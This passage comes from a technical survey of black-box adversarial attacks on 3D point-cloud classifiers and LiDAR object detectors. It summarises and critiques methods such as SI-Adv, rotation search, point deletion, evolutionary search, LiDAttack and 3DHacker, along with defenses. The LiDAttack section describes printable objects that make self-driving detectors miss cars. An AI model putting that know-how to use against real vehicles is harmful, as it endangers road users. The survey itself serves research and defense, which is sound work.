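PointNet++ was also much harder to attack than the others. This may be because its random sampling makes the scores noisy, which can lead the attacker to keep a useless move or reject a good one. Querying the same cloud several times would show how noisy the scores were.

SimBA+ also used a surrogate, but needed only 3–14% fewer queries than SimBA. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between different models' raw gradients. These gradients can also point off the surface. On PointNet++, PAConv and CurveNet, SimBA+ had a Hausdorff distance about twice that of SI-Adv and 1.7–2.0 times that of plain SimBA, so it was apparently pushing points outwards. On the same three networks, SI-Adv caused modestly less distortion than plain SimBA, with a Chamfer distance 13–15% lower and a Hausdorff distance about 7% lower.

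The smallest saving was on SimpleView, which is really an image network. This fits the idea that a surrogate's ranking is less useful when the target processes the shape very differently.

The attack depends heavily on how points are ranked. When Huang and colleagues ranked points by saliency, which measures the effect of deleting a point, the attack on PointNet++ succeeded 92.6% of the time and took 987.9 queries on average. That is worse than SimBA's random order. They argue that deleting a point resembles moving it a long way, while the attack needs to know the effect of a slight movement. But a step of 0.32 isn't slight, so this can't be the whole explanation. An experiment that kept the sensitivity ranking but moved each point in a random direction along the surface would separate the value of the ranking from the value of the direction.

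The choice of surrogate mattered much less. With PointNet in place of DGCNN, SI-Adv needed 105.7 queries on SimpleView, 55.3 on PAConv and 86.6 on CurveNet, 3–6% more than with DGCNN. Its success rate fell slightly, to between 98.6% and 99.7%. An attacker still needs a surrogate, but can use an old and simple model such as PointNet.

A surrogate can make query counts look much better if the attack starts from an adversarial example already built on that surrogate. Suppose 60% of such examples already fool the target. Each of these takes one query to confirm, and if the rest take 100 each, the average is only about 41. SI-Adv starts from the clean point cloud, so its averages measure how many queries the search itself needs.

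### Reducing distortion with Eidos

*Eidos* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) splits the attack into two phases. While the model still gives the right label, the attack follows the gradient of the classification loss. Once the label is wrong, it reduces the distortion, moving only at right angles to that gradient so that the label stays wrong. It can reduce several measures of distortion in turn, including Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and changes in curvature. The two-phase idea comes from a white-box attack on images.

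They also adapted Eidos to the score-based setting and tested it on PAConv, again with DGCNN as the surrogate and a step of 0.32. All four attacks in the table succeeded every time. SimBA++ builds on SimBA+.

| Attack | ℓ₂ movement | Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 3.93 | 11.11 | 10.40 | 100 |
| SimBA++ | 4.09 | 12.40 | 21.86 | 87 |
| SI-Adv | 3.73 | 7.63 | 8.76 | 96 |
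| Eidos | 3.52 | 7.35 | 8.56 | 109 |

Eidos distorts the clouds 2–6% less than SI-Adv and takes 13% longer. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues don't report query counts, so it isn't clear how many more queries, if any, this small improvement requires. It probably requires some, because in the second phase the attacker has to keep checking that the model still mislabels the cloud.

SI-Adv's row doesn't match Huang and colleagues' results on the same target. By the √T·ε bound, an average movement of 3.73 with steps of 0.32 requires moving at least (3.73/0.32)² ≈ 136 points per cloud on average, and so at least 136 queries. Huang and colleagues needed only 53.9 queries, and their Chamfer and Hausdorff distances were about half as large. The two groups may have trained PAConv differently, chosen different clouds or stopped the attack at different points. Eidos's small lead over SI-Adv comes from a test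 in which SI-Adv did much worse than in its original evaluation.

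## Heuristic search over rotations, deletions and added points

An attacker with query access can also search by trial and error, without estimating a gradient. They test some candidates, then generate new ones similar to the best. Heuristic searches that work this way include Thompson sampling, genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and particle swarms. These searches only compare results, so sudden jumps in a network's output have little effect on them, but in practice they aren't guaranteed to find the best attack.

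Heuristic search is easiest when there are few numbers to choose. Three angles describe any rotation, and similar rotations give similar clouds, so the attacker also gets some information about nearby rotations from each try. A 1,024-point cloud has 3,072 coordinates. Even two choices for each give $2^{3072}$ combinations, and the attacker learns little from a success about which coordinates caused it.

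### Choosing rotations with Thompson sampling

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, attack classifiers just by rotating the object. An isometry is a transformation, such as a rotation, that keeps all distances the same. They choose the rotations with Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with unknown chances of success, called "bandit arms" after slot machines.

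The attacker divides the range of each of the three angles into d equal intervals. With angles from −180° to 180° and d = 4, this gives 64 regions, each of which is one arm. The attacker's belief about a region's success rate is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose mean is α/(α + β). Every region starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each try then has four steps:

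1. Draw a random success rate from every region's distribution.
2. Take the region with the highest draw and pick a random rotation inside it.
3. Rotate the cloud and query the target. The reward r is 1 if the target misclassifies the cloud and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update that region's belief, leaving the others alone:

$$(\alpha, \beta) \leftarrow (\alpha + r,\; \beta + 1 - r)$$

Suppose region A has had two successes and one failure, so the attacker's belief about it is Beta(3, 2) with mean 0.6, while region B is still at Beta(1, 1) with mean 0.5. The attacker draws 0.55 for A and 0.71 for B, so it tries a rotation from B. B then becomes Beta(2, 1) with mean 0.67 if the target misclassifies the cloud, or Beta(1, 2) with mean 0.33 if it doesn't. Draws for regions with few tries vary widely, so the attacker still explores those regions occasionally.

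The attacker carries its beliefs over from one cloud to the next, so it gradually learns which rotations fool the model in general. The reward depends only on the label. The published algorithm uses confidence scores to choose the best of several tries, but an attacker who stops at the first success doesn't need them.

The table shows success rates, in percent, on 2,000 ModelNet40 clouds minus those the model misclassified before the attack. RS-CNN is a convolutional network that learns from the spatial relations between points.

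| Tries allowed per cloud | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | RS-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| 2 | 96.9 | 91.3 | 89.8 | 94.2 |
| 10 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 97.3 | 96.8 |

If the attacker stops at the first success, these figures imply an average of at most about two queries per cloud. SI-Adv, which slides points along the surface, needed about 30 queries on PointNet, its easiest target.

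It isn't clear how much of this success comes from Thompson sampling. A single try already fools the models 80–93% of the time, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues treat the one-try attack as equivalent to a random rotation. They don't report results for purely random rotations with the same number of tries as Thompson sampling. Learning from earlier tries probably matters more when the attacker can only tilt the object slightly, because success then depends more on the angle.

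They also suggest that transfer, heuristic search and gradient estimation, the main black-box methods for images, may not work in 3D because the data have a different structure. The only evidence they cite is that earlier attacks transferred poorly. SimBA's greedy search later succeeded on at least 94.9% of point clouds, which counts against the suggestion. Thompson sampling is itself a general-purpose heuristic, and this version is specific to 3D only in its choice of angles.

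Their white-box attack starts from a rotation found by Thompson sampling and then distorts the object slightly. Its clouds fooled other models 80.6–95.8% of the time, far more often than CoSA's. But a single try of the black-box attack, which chooses a rotation without any surrogate, did nearly as well. On DGCNN, for example, it succeeded 79.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% for white-box clouds made for PointNet. Across all pairs of models, the surrogate added at most ten percentage points.

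### Is a rotated object a fair adversarial example?

A rotated object is in one respect a better adversarial example than most, because rotation doesn't change what the object is. A traffic cone on its side is still a cone, and a robot or a car may well come across one. NoPain's blends of two objects, however, may have lost their original label.

A rotation can exceed the usual limits on distortion even though it doesn't change an object's shape. Turning an object by 11.25° can change a coordinate of a point at radius 1 by 0.195, which is above the common limit of 0.18. A half-turn can give a very large Chamfer distance.

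The main objection is that the models were not trained on tilted objects. ModelNet40's shapes mostly stand upright, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained their target models with random turns about the vertical axis only. A model that fails on an upside-down car may lack training data, whereas an adversarial example is supposed to expose errors very close to inputs that the model handles well. Orientation can also be a legitimate way to identify an object, since an upturned bowl looks rather like a lampshade.

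This objection mostly does not apply to small tilts. The next table shows the success rate on PointNet when the attacker has up to 100 tries and can rotate the object by at most the stated angle about each axis.

| Largest angle per axis | 45° | 22.5° | 11.25° | 5.6° | 2.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 99.4 | 98.2 | 69.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 |

Rotating an object by 11.25° about each of the three axes turns it by about 19° overall, and few people would have trouble recognising a chair at that angle. The 69.5% result is therefore more meaningful than the 98.3% for unrestricted rotations. Below 6° per axis, the attack mostly fails.

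Training on rotated objects is an obvious defense, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues rotated every training cloud at random, PointNet's average accuracy fell to 69.5%. Rotating only 10–30% of them kept accuracy around 90%, but the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

*ART-Point* (Wang, Yang and Tao, 2022) instead trains models on the rotations that most increase their loss. It finds these by following the loss gradient with respect to the three rotation angles, and stores them by class because a rotation that fools the model on one bench often fools it on other benches too. The paper compares the resulting models with rotation-invariant and rotation-equivariant ones. Rotation-invariant models use only quantities that don't change when the object turns, such as distances and angles between points. In rotation-equivariant models, the internal features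 turn with the object, so the network can discard the orientation at the end. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 in percent, and the last column shows accuracy under the paper's own gradient-based rotation attack.

| Model | Upright objects | Random rotations | Rotation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, trained on random rotations | 76.7 | 74.4 | 55.6 |
| PointNet, trained on harmful rotations | 85.5 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
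| PointNet, equivariant version | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| DGCNN, trained on random rotations | 87.6 | 85.7 | 65.6 |
| DGCNN, trained on harmful rotations | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| DGCNN, equivariant version | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| SFCNN, rotation-invariant | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.1 |

Rotating the object doesn't change the accuracy of the equivariant and invariant models, so the attack doesn't work on them at all. However, they are less accurate on upright objects. An ordinary DGCNN scores 92.9% and an ordinary PointNet 89.2%, and the equivariant versions score about three and twelve percentage points lower, respectively.

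Training on harmful rotations seems to make networks both accurate and robust, but the results are a little odd. An attack that looks for the worst rotation should lower accuracy more than a random one, yet both networks trained this way were slightly more accurate under attack than under random rotations. Perhaps the attack keeps finding the kinds of rotation that the networks trained on. Wang, Yang and Tao also report that this attack succeeded on 12.8% of the clouds that the trained PointNet had classified correctly. That would cut its accuracy from 85.5% to about 75%, but the reported accuracy under attack is 85.6%.

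They report that the Thompson-sampling attack's success fell from 89.8–96.9% on ordinary models to 3.1–9.7% on the trained ones. The figures for ordinary models are identical to those of Zhao, Wu and colleagues for two tries per cloud. If the trained models also faced only two tries, ten would probably fool them more often, but the fall is still large. Ordinary point-cloud classifiers are vulnerable to rotation, but a designer who expects rotated inputs can remove this weakness.

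### Searching for points to delete

Deleting points leaves the remaining points in place, so it creates no spikes for a person or an outlier filter to detect. For an object with $n$ points, the attacker must choose among $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of points to delete. *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2019) narrows this search to the critical points, those that affect the result of max-pooling.

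Their algorithm ranks the critical points and removes them one at a time. It keeps a deletion if the model's confidence in the true class falls or stays the same, and otherwise puts the point back. Deleting a critical point can make another point critical, so the algorithm recalculates the critical points as it goes. Once the predicted label changes, it tries restoring each deleted point and keeps every restoration that leaves the cloud misclassified. SimBA's greedy search has no equivalent of this last step, which undoes unnecessary deletions.

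In the white-box version, the attacker reads the critical points from PointNet's pooling layer. In the black-box version, the attacker finds them by deleting each point in turn and checking whether the output changes. For the 2,048-point clouds in these experiments, one full check takes 2,049 queries, including one for the original cloud. The attacker needs confidence scores because removing a single point rarely changes the label.

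The black-box version also assumes the target is built like PointNet. In DGCNN, deleting a point can change its neighbours' features, so a change in the output wouldn't show that the point itself was critical. Zhao, Wu and colleagues call their rotation attack the first black-box attack on point clouds, but this deletion search came out a year earlier.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska tested the search on 200 objects per dataset. They cut real LiDAR scans of cars, trucks and other objects out of KITTI, a collection of driving scenes recorded from a car. The table shows PointNet's accuracy in percent as the share of deleted points rises, with the figure for random deletion after the slash.

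| Dataset | None deleted | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 82.5 | 17.9 / 79.4 | 4.1 / 78.2 | 0 / 74.3 |
| KITTI | 73.0 | 49.5 / 72.5 | 37.5 / 72.0 | 0 / 68.5 |

Deleting random points has little effect, because only 450 to 500 of the 2,048 points are critical. PointNet has almost as many critical points when the cloud has 1,024 points, so adding points to a cloud mostly adds ones the model ignores. Some objects were misclassified after very few deletions. Removing 32 points made PointNet label a man in a winter coat as a plant, and removing 26 made it label a car as a sofa.

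On KITTI, the black-box version of the attack on PointNet reached exactly the same accuracies as the white-box version, but took 24.3 seconds per object instead of 5.1 because it had no access to the model's internals. Deletion guided by geometric features avoids the queries that the black-box version needs, but it changed far fewer predictions.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska prove that their algorithm finds the smallest possible deletion if it tries every order of deletions. No computer could do that with hundreds of critical points, and on ModelNet40 they stopped each search after five seconds. They also present the attack as a test of occlusion, where one object hides part of another. Real occlusion usually hides a whole region, but this search can remove points scattered over the entire object. Searching over the positions and angles of a few hiding planes would be closer to the real problem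 and involve far fewer parameters.

### Evolving the positions of a few points

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate attacks, combines the better ones and discards the rest. The best-known image example is the one-pixel attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). Each candidate has five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. With 400 candidates and up to 100 rounds, an attack can take about 40,000 queries. The method fooled AlexNet, an early image classifier, on 16.0% of ImageNet pictures, and three networks on 22.6–35.2% of CIFAR-10's small images.

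Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues adapted the method, called differential evolution, to point clouds. To make a new candidate, they start from the best one so far and add part of the difference between two others:

$$t = a_{\text{best}} + m\,(a_1 - a_2)$$

If the best candidate puts a point at x = 0.5, the other two put it at 0.3 and 0.1, and m is 0.5, the new position is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The search then mixes some of the numbers computed this way into an existing candidate. The result replaces that candidate only if it scores better. The steps shrink automatically as the candidates become more alike, because their size depends on the differences between candidates.

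They used 100 candidates and 10 rounds, or about 1,100 queries. The table compares the success rates (in percent) of this search and their gradient-based attack on ModelNet40.

| Points moved | PointNet, evolution | PointNet, gradients | DGCNN, evolution | DGCNN, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7 | 25.0 | 66.3 | 36.5 |
| 10 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| 150 | 89.1 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 97.3 |

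With one point to move, the search did better than the gradient attack, even though it had less access to the model. A gradient only describes the effect of a small movement, while the search can try putting the point somewhere completely different. The search lost this advantage with 150 points, which have 450 coordinates. This is consistent with heuristic search being suited to small problems, but the pattern was less regular when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class. In that setting, the search did better on PointNet even with 150 points, at 65.8% compared with 43.1%.

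The one-point attack succeeds more often than the one-pixel attack and uses far fewer queries, probably mostly because a point can move freely.

Evolutionary search can also handle thousands of numbers. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and Sharma, 2018) used a genetic algorithm on whole CIFAR-10 images, which also have 3,072 values, and needed about 2,568 times fewer queries than ZOO, although ZOO is an inefficient baseline.

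Takahashi, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for 3D Point Clouds Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, randomly increase or decrease the number of moved points, then use an evolutionary algorithm to adjust how far the points move. A second version treats small movement and a strong attack as separate goals. This kind of search can keep several compromises, from weak but barely visible to strong but obvious, so the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance how much each goal matters. On ModelNet40, they report a higher success rate than classic algorithms, with acceptable distortion.

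### Adding points that a LiDAR could return

A self-driving car's software has to find objects in a whole scene, not just classify one that has already been isolated. An attacker usually can't edit the scan. A LiDAR won't normally record a point hidden behind a solid surface, and any real object placed in the scene blocks the view of what is behind it.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) treats the sensor's limits, rather than visibility, as the main constraint on attackers who fire their own lasers at the sensor, because people don't look at a car's point clouds. According to Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, earlier work reported that such an attacker can create around 100 fake points, of which only 60 are reliable.

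An attacker can also put a real object in the scene. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes an early black-box search for the object's shape. The attacker randomly shifts the vertices of a mesh, keeps the best few versions and repeats. Because every candidate is a mesh, the attacker can compute the points a LiDAR would record.

*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searches over 5 to 40 points within 0.2 metres of a target (a car, pedestrian or cyclist) to make the detector miss or misclassify it. For each candidate set of points, it builds a small solid object and simulates a scan by calculating where each laser beam would hit the object's surface. The detector receives only the simulated returns. The attacker can later 3D-print the object.

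The search works like this:

- **Encoding.** Each coordinate becomes a string of 32 bits, so ten points make a string of 960 bits.
- **Scoring.** While the detector still recognises the target with confidence C, the candidate's fitness is 1 − C. Once the detector misses the target, the fitness is
$$(1 - C) + \frac{a}{1 + d_1} + \frac{b}{1 + d_2}$$
where $d_1$ is the Chamfer distance to the target, $d_2$ is the distance between the added points, and a and b are weights. If the detector gives a wrong class, C replaces 1 − C. The attacker therefore fools the detector first and makes the object compact afterwards.
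- **Selection.** A candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. If two candidates have fitness 0.2 and 0.4, the second is twice as likely to be chosen.
- **Crossover and mutation.** The attacker cuts two parents' strings at the same place, swaps the ends, and then changes some bits at random. The fittest candidates have the lowest chance of being altered.

The encoding looks inefficient because the bits represent an ordinary floating-point number, in which some bits affect the value far more than others. Flipping one bit of the coordinate 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes it by 0.00000006. Many mutations must therefore be either useless or far outside the 0.2-metre limit.

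Simulated annealing then refines the candidates with small random shifts. In its standard form, it always keeps an improvement and keeps a candidate whose fitness is lower by Δ with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

The temperature T starts high so the search can leave a poor region, then falls so the search can settle. Chen and colleagues lower T from 300 to 1.4. But until the attack succeeds, fitness lies between 0 and 1, so the change in fitness, Δ, can't exceed 1. Even at the final temperature, the standard rule would accept the worst possible change about half the time, making the search close to random. Their printed rule multiplies by T instead of dividing by it and reverses the test for improvement, so their code probably differs from it. Running the attack without annealing would show whether this step helps.

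A particle swarm could search the same coordinates without the bit strings. Each candidate x has a velocity v, which pulls it towards p, the best position it has found itself, and g, the best that any candidate has found:

$$v \leftarrow w v + c_1(p - x) + c_2(g - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

Here w sets how much of the old velocity remains, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are random at each step. If x = 0.2, v = 0.04, p = 0.3, g = 0.5 and all three factors are 0.5, the new velocity is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.22 and the coordinate moves to 0.42. *They Might NOT Be Giants* (2019) adapts swarms to images, and *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020) says that swarms find good solutions in few queries.

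### How well LiDAttack works

Chen and colleagues tested three detectors. PointRCNN reads points directly, PointPillars groups them into vertical columns, and PV-RCNN++ combines points with a 3D grid. The table shows success rates (%) for clearly visible cars in KITTI.

| Points added | PointRCNN | PointPillars | PV-RCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 44 | 23 |
| 10 | 83 | 82 | 55 |
| 20 | 90 | 93 | 64 |
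| 40 | 98 | 99 | 80 |

Adding 40 points instead of five made the attack more effective, even though the search had to set 120 coordinates rather than 15. Cyclists and partly hidden cars were easier to attack, probably because fewer laser beams hit them, so the added points make up a larger share of the detector's input.

The printed objects, up to 0.2 metres along each side, also worked. Indoors, they caused errors 90% of the time on PointRCNN and PointPillars and 75% on PV-RCNN++. An ordinary flowerpot or box in their place caused errors at most 15% of the time, so the shape mattered, not just the presence of an extra object. Outdoors, an object beside a bicycle about 6.7 metres from the sensor worked more than 80% of the time when turned by up to 6°. Larger turns weakened the attack, which is a limitation because a passing car's sensor would scan the object from many angles. *Revisiting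 Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) also finds that simulation can be a good guide to what works physically.

Chen and colleagues don't report how many queries LiDAttack needs. With their settings of 20 candidates and 1,000 generations, the search can make 20,000 evaluations, not counting annealing. Annealing would add about 5.3 million if it ran in full on every candidate in every generation. Nobody could make that many queries to a car as it drives past. Most attacks may need far fewer, but the search is clearly meant for an attacker who has their own copy of the detector and can prepare the object in advance.

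LiDAttack may not work on every detector. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) ran it on CenterPoint, which finds objects by their centres, using the nuScenes driving dataset. CenterPoint's average precision for cars, a combined measure of missed and false detections, rose by 0.1%. A white-box attack that shifts points cut it by 65.5%, so CenterPoint isn't robust in general. Average precision covers all the cars in a dataset, while Chen and colleagues counted individual attacks, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, an attack that succeeded 80–99% of the time should have lowered average precision at least slightly. CenterPoint is one of the older detectors in the study, but across all their attacks Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are no more robust.

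One small object may also not be enough to fool many different detectors. In simulated driving scenes, *OBJVanish* (2025) found that changing a single object's attributes didn't produce an attack that worked across LiDAR detectors, while combinations of several objects affected most of them.

LiDAttack nevertheless remains a standard test. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali et al., 2026) includes it in its toolkit as the black-box attack on object detection. For segmentation, which labels every part of a scene, the paper uses Square Attack, which was designed for images. The attack needs no adapting because the tested networks turn each scan into a depth image, with one row per laser beam and one column per horizontal angle (64 × 1,024, for example).

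## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Attackers who see only the predicted label can't use small changes in confidence to guide their search the way SimBA does. Instead, they usually start with an input that the target model already misclassifies, however distorted it is, and gradually make it more like the original while keeping the label wrong.

### Following the decision boundary between two images

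*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for images. It starts from random noise, or from an image of the chosen class if the attack is targeted. At each step, the attacker makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original image constant, then a small move towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise goes back to the previous one. The attacker adjusts the size of the sideways moves until about half of them succeed, the rate expected beside a nearly flat decision boundary.

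On three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack's final changes to the images were smaller than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong white-box method. But it needs a great many queries, partly because it does not use failed moves to choose later ones.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, make use of the failures too. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current adversarial picture $\tilde x$ with the original $x^*$ as $x = \alpha x^* + (1-\alpha)\tilde x$, and use binary search to raise α until the label is only just wrong. The blend x is now beside the boundary.
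2. Estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the adversarial region.
3. Move along the normal, halving the step if the correct label returns, then go back to step 1.

Each query in the binary search halves the remaining range of α. At the precision Chen and colleagues use for Euclidean distance, the search takes 18 queries for an input with 3,072 values and 26 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

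To estimate the normal, the attacker tests B random directions $u_b$ of length 1, each with a small step δ:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \varphi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here φ is 1 if the attack succeeds on the test input and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the adversarial region is everything to the right of a vertical line. The attack keeps the direction (0.6, 0.8), which leads into the region, and reverses (−0.8, 0.6), which leads out of it, to get (0.8, −0.6). The average of the two is (0.7, 0.1), which points almost straight to the right. In practice, the binary search stops slightly inside the adversarial region, so more than half of the tests may succeed. Subtracting the average of φ from each value of φ reduces the error this causes.

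Stepping into the adversarial region and then back towards the original brings the picture closer to the original. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), the decision boundary is the line x = 1, and the current picture is at (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the original. A step of 0.5 along the boundary's normal moves the picture to (1.5, 1). Blending it with the original until it reaches the boundary moves it to (1, 0.67), which is 1.20 from the original.

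A label turns out to be nearly as informative as a score here. If the boundary is close to flat, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2B/\pi}{d + 2B/\pi}}$$

for an input with d values. With 100 queries, this gives 0.14 for a cloud of 1,024 points, compared with 0.13 for the paired tests that NES makes using scores. The comparison holds only at the boundary, though, so a label-only attacker has to keep spending queries to return there.

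The table shows the median Euclidean distance between the adversarial image and the original for two ResNet classifiers. In each cell, the first figure is for the Boundary Attack and the second for HopSkipJump.

| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 2.78 / 0.56 | 2.34 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 7.83 / 2.53 | 5.91 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.21 |
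| ImageNet, any wrong class | 36.86 / 9.75 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 2.71 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | 87.49 / 71.99 | 82.91 / 38.79 | 40.92 / 10.95 |

Targeted attacks are much harder, especially on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because the attacks start from an arbitrary image of the target class, which can leave the search stuck in a bad local minimum. More recent image attacks need fewer queries. For example, *ADBA* (2024) reports significantly better results than four earlier label-only attacks across six ImageNet models.

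### Why two point clouds don't blend

Averaging two photographs leaves both objects visible, because each pixel is averaged with the pixel in the same place. The points of two clouds have no such natural pairing, so the result of averaging them depends on the arbitrary order in which each cloud's points are listed.

Even blending a shape with itself can destroy it. If two copies of a hollow sphere of radius 1 have the same points listed in different random orders, each blended point lies midway between two unrelated points on the sphere, typically about 0.7 from the centre. The blended points therefore fill the inside of the sphere.

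This matters because HopSkipJump blends at every round. When the adversarial cloud is an altered copy of the original, each point corresponds to one in the original, so the blend makes sense. The first blend of a targeted attack is a problem because it mixes the original with a different object. One simple fix would be to pair nearby points before averaging them, which would also work for the two spheres. The main attacks on point clouds use a different method.

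### 3DHacker blends shapes by frequency

*3DHacker* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) blends the graph Fourier transforms of two point clouds instead of their coordinates. The transform lists a shape's components from coarse to fine, so the attacker can match the coarsest component of one object with the coarsest of the other, whatever order the points are in. An earlier paper, *Exploring the Devil in Graph Spectral Domain for 3D Point Cloud Attacks*, perturbed these transforms directly.

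Suppose the original object has two linked points, at positions 0 and 2, and the other object has points at 4 and 0, listed in that order. Averaging the coordinates gives 2 and 1, so the points are closer together than in either object. The transform instead describes each pair by its average and half its difference. These are 1 and 1 for the original and 2 and 2 for the other object. Averaging them gives 1.5 and 1.5, which puts the points at 0 and 3.

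The sign of each component is arbitrary, which may be a weakness of the method. If the second object's half-difference came out as −2, the blend would have a half-difference of −0.5, and the points would again be at 2 and 1. Tao and colleagues don't explain how they choose the signs.

They blend the low and high frequencies with separate weights:

$$\hat x_{low} = \alpha_{low}\,\hat s_{low} + (1-\alpha_{low})\,\hat t_{low}, \qquad \hat x_{high} = \alpha_{high}\,\hat s_{high} + (1-\alpha_{high})\,\hat t_{high}$$

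where $\hat s$ and $\hat t$ are the transforms of the original and the other object. The weights start at 0.85 and 0.2, so the blend keeps 85% of the original's coarse shape but takes 80% of its fine detail from the other object. This is nearly the opposite of AOF, which changes only the coarse shape in order to transfer better. If the blend doesn't fool the target, the attacker gradually lowers the weights until it does.

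The attacker makes several blends using different objects, keeps those that fool the target, and picks the least distorted. An inverse transform turns this blend back into points, presumably using the original's graph. If so, each blended point corresponds to a point in the original, and the attacker can safely average coordinates from then on. The rest of the attack closely follows HopSkipJump, with 200 rounds of binary search and 50 random tests per round.

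Tao and colleagues compared three starting points on PointNet, keeping the rest of the attack the same. The table shows how distorted the final point clouds were.

| Starting point | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral blend | 0.0136 | 0.0017 |
| Coordinate blend | 0.0275 | 0.0038 |
| Random noise added to the original | 0.0256 | 0.0023 |

Spectral blending roughly halves the Hausdorff distance. Coordinate blending is slightly worse than adding noise, so the second object seems to contribute nothing useful when the attacker averages coordinates.

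Tao and colleagues also applied HopSkipJump to point clouds. *Supplementary Material for "3DHacker"* (2023) reports that its Hausdorff distance on PointNet is 0.1284, more than nine times that of 3DHacker. A gap that large is hard to trust, because HopSkipJump's other reported distances seem inconsistent. Its $\ell_2$ movement of 1.18 implies that a point's average squared movement was about 0.0014, but its Chamfer distance is 0.0695. If the Chamfer distance averages squared distances, as Tao and colleagues describe, it should be no larger than the average squared movement, since a point's nearest neighbour in the original cloud can't be farther away than its own old position. They also don't report how many queries HopSkipJump had. It probably distorts shapes more than 3DHacker, but perhaps by much less than a factor of nine.

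Tao and colleagues describe 3DHacker as the first hard-label attack on point clouds, but it is at most the first that follows the decision boundary. Sun and colleagues had already tested a label-only attack in 2020, and the rotation search with Thompson sampling can also run on labels alone.

### Getting stuck on the boundary

Because the decision boundary is curved, repeated steps along it may not lead to the point closest to the original, as they would if it were flat. A cloud can end up in a small pocket of the adversarial region, where almost any small step brings back the correct label. The tests then give little information about which direction to move, and the attack stops improving even though a much less distorted cloud exists beyond the next bulge of the boundary. Tao and colleagues found that some clouds stay unchanged from the start of the 200 rounds.

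Image attacks can get stuck too, as HopSkipJump's targeted results suggest. On a point cloud, taking a longer step to escape moves some points far off the surface. These outliers are hard to pull back in later rounds because the misclassification depends largely on them.

3DHacker switches to a spectral walk whenever a round of coordinate walking fails to move the cloud. It adds random noise to the Fourier coefficients, estimates a direction from the predicted labels, and takes a large step. On PointNet, combining the two walks gave a Hausdorff distance of 0.0136, compared with 0.0198 for coordinate walks alone and 0.0598 for spectral walks alone. The large spectral steps seem to get the cloud moving again, so that the smaller coordinate steps can then reduce the distortion.

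It isn't clear that the Fourier transform itself helps. The transform only rotates the coordinate space, so it preserves distances, and adding the same amount of random noise to every coefficient is statistically the same as adding it to every coordinate. With a fixed graph, the spectral walk would therefore be an ordinary walk with a longer step. The spectral step has a length of 5.0, while the coordinate step in round 100 is 0.1 if the cloud is still at a distance of 1 from the original.

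The walk would differ in substance if the noise favoured certain frequencies or the graph changed during the attack, but Tao and colleagues describe neither. They illustrate the outliers from long coordinate steps with a picture. Measuring the distortion from coordinate steps of length 5.0 would show whether the transform adds anything.

### Learned weights and a semicircular search

*Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* extends 3DHacker, which came from the same group. It replaces the fixed blending weights with learned ones, because a weight that suits blending a chair with a stool may not suit blending an aeroplane with a lamp.

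The attacker first trains a small network to tell blended clouds from ordinary ones, and uses its gradients to find weights whose blends the network classifies as ordinary. A penalty keeps most of the change in the fine detail. These steps require a collection of objects from the relevant classes, but not the target model. The attacker stores the weights by class and picks from them at random during the attack. Computing new weights for every pair of objects lowered the Hausdorff distance only from 0.0123 to 0.0117, but raised the time per cloud from 2.4 to 14.7 seconds.

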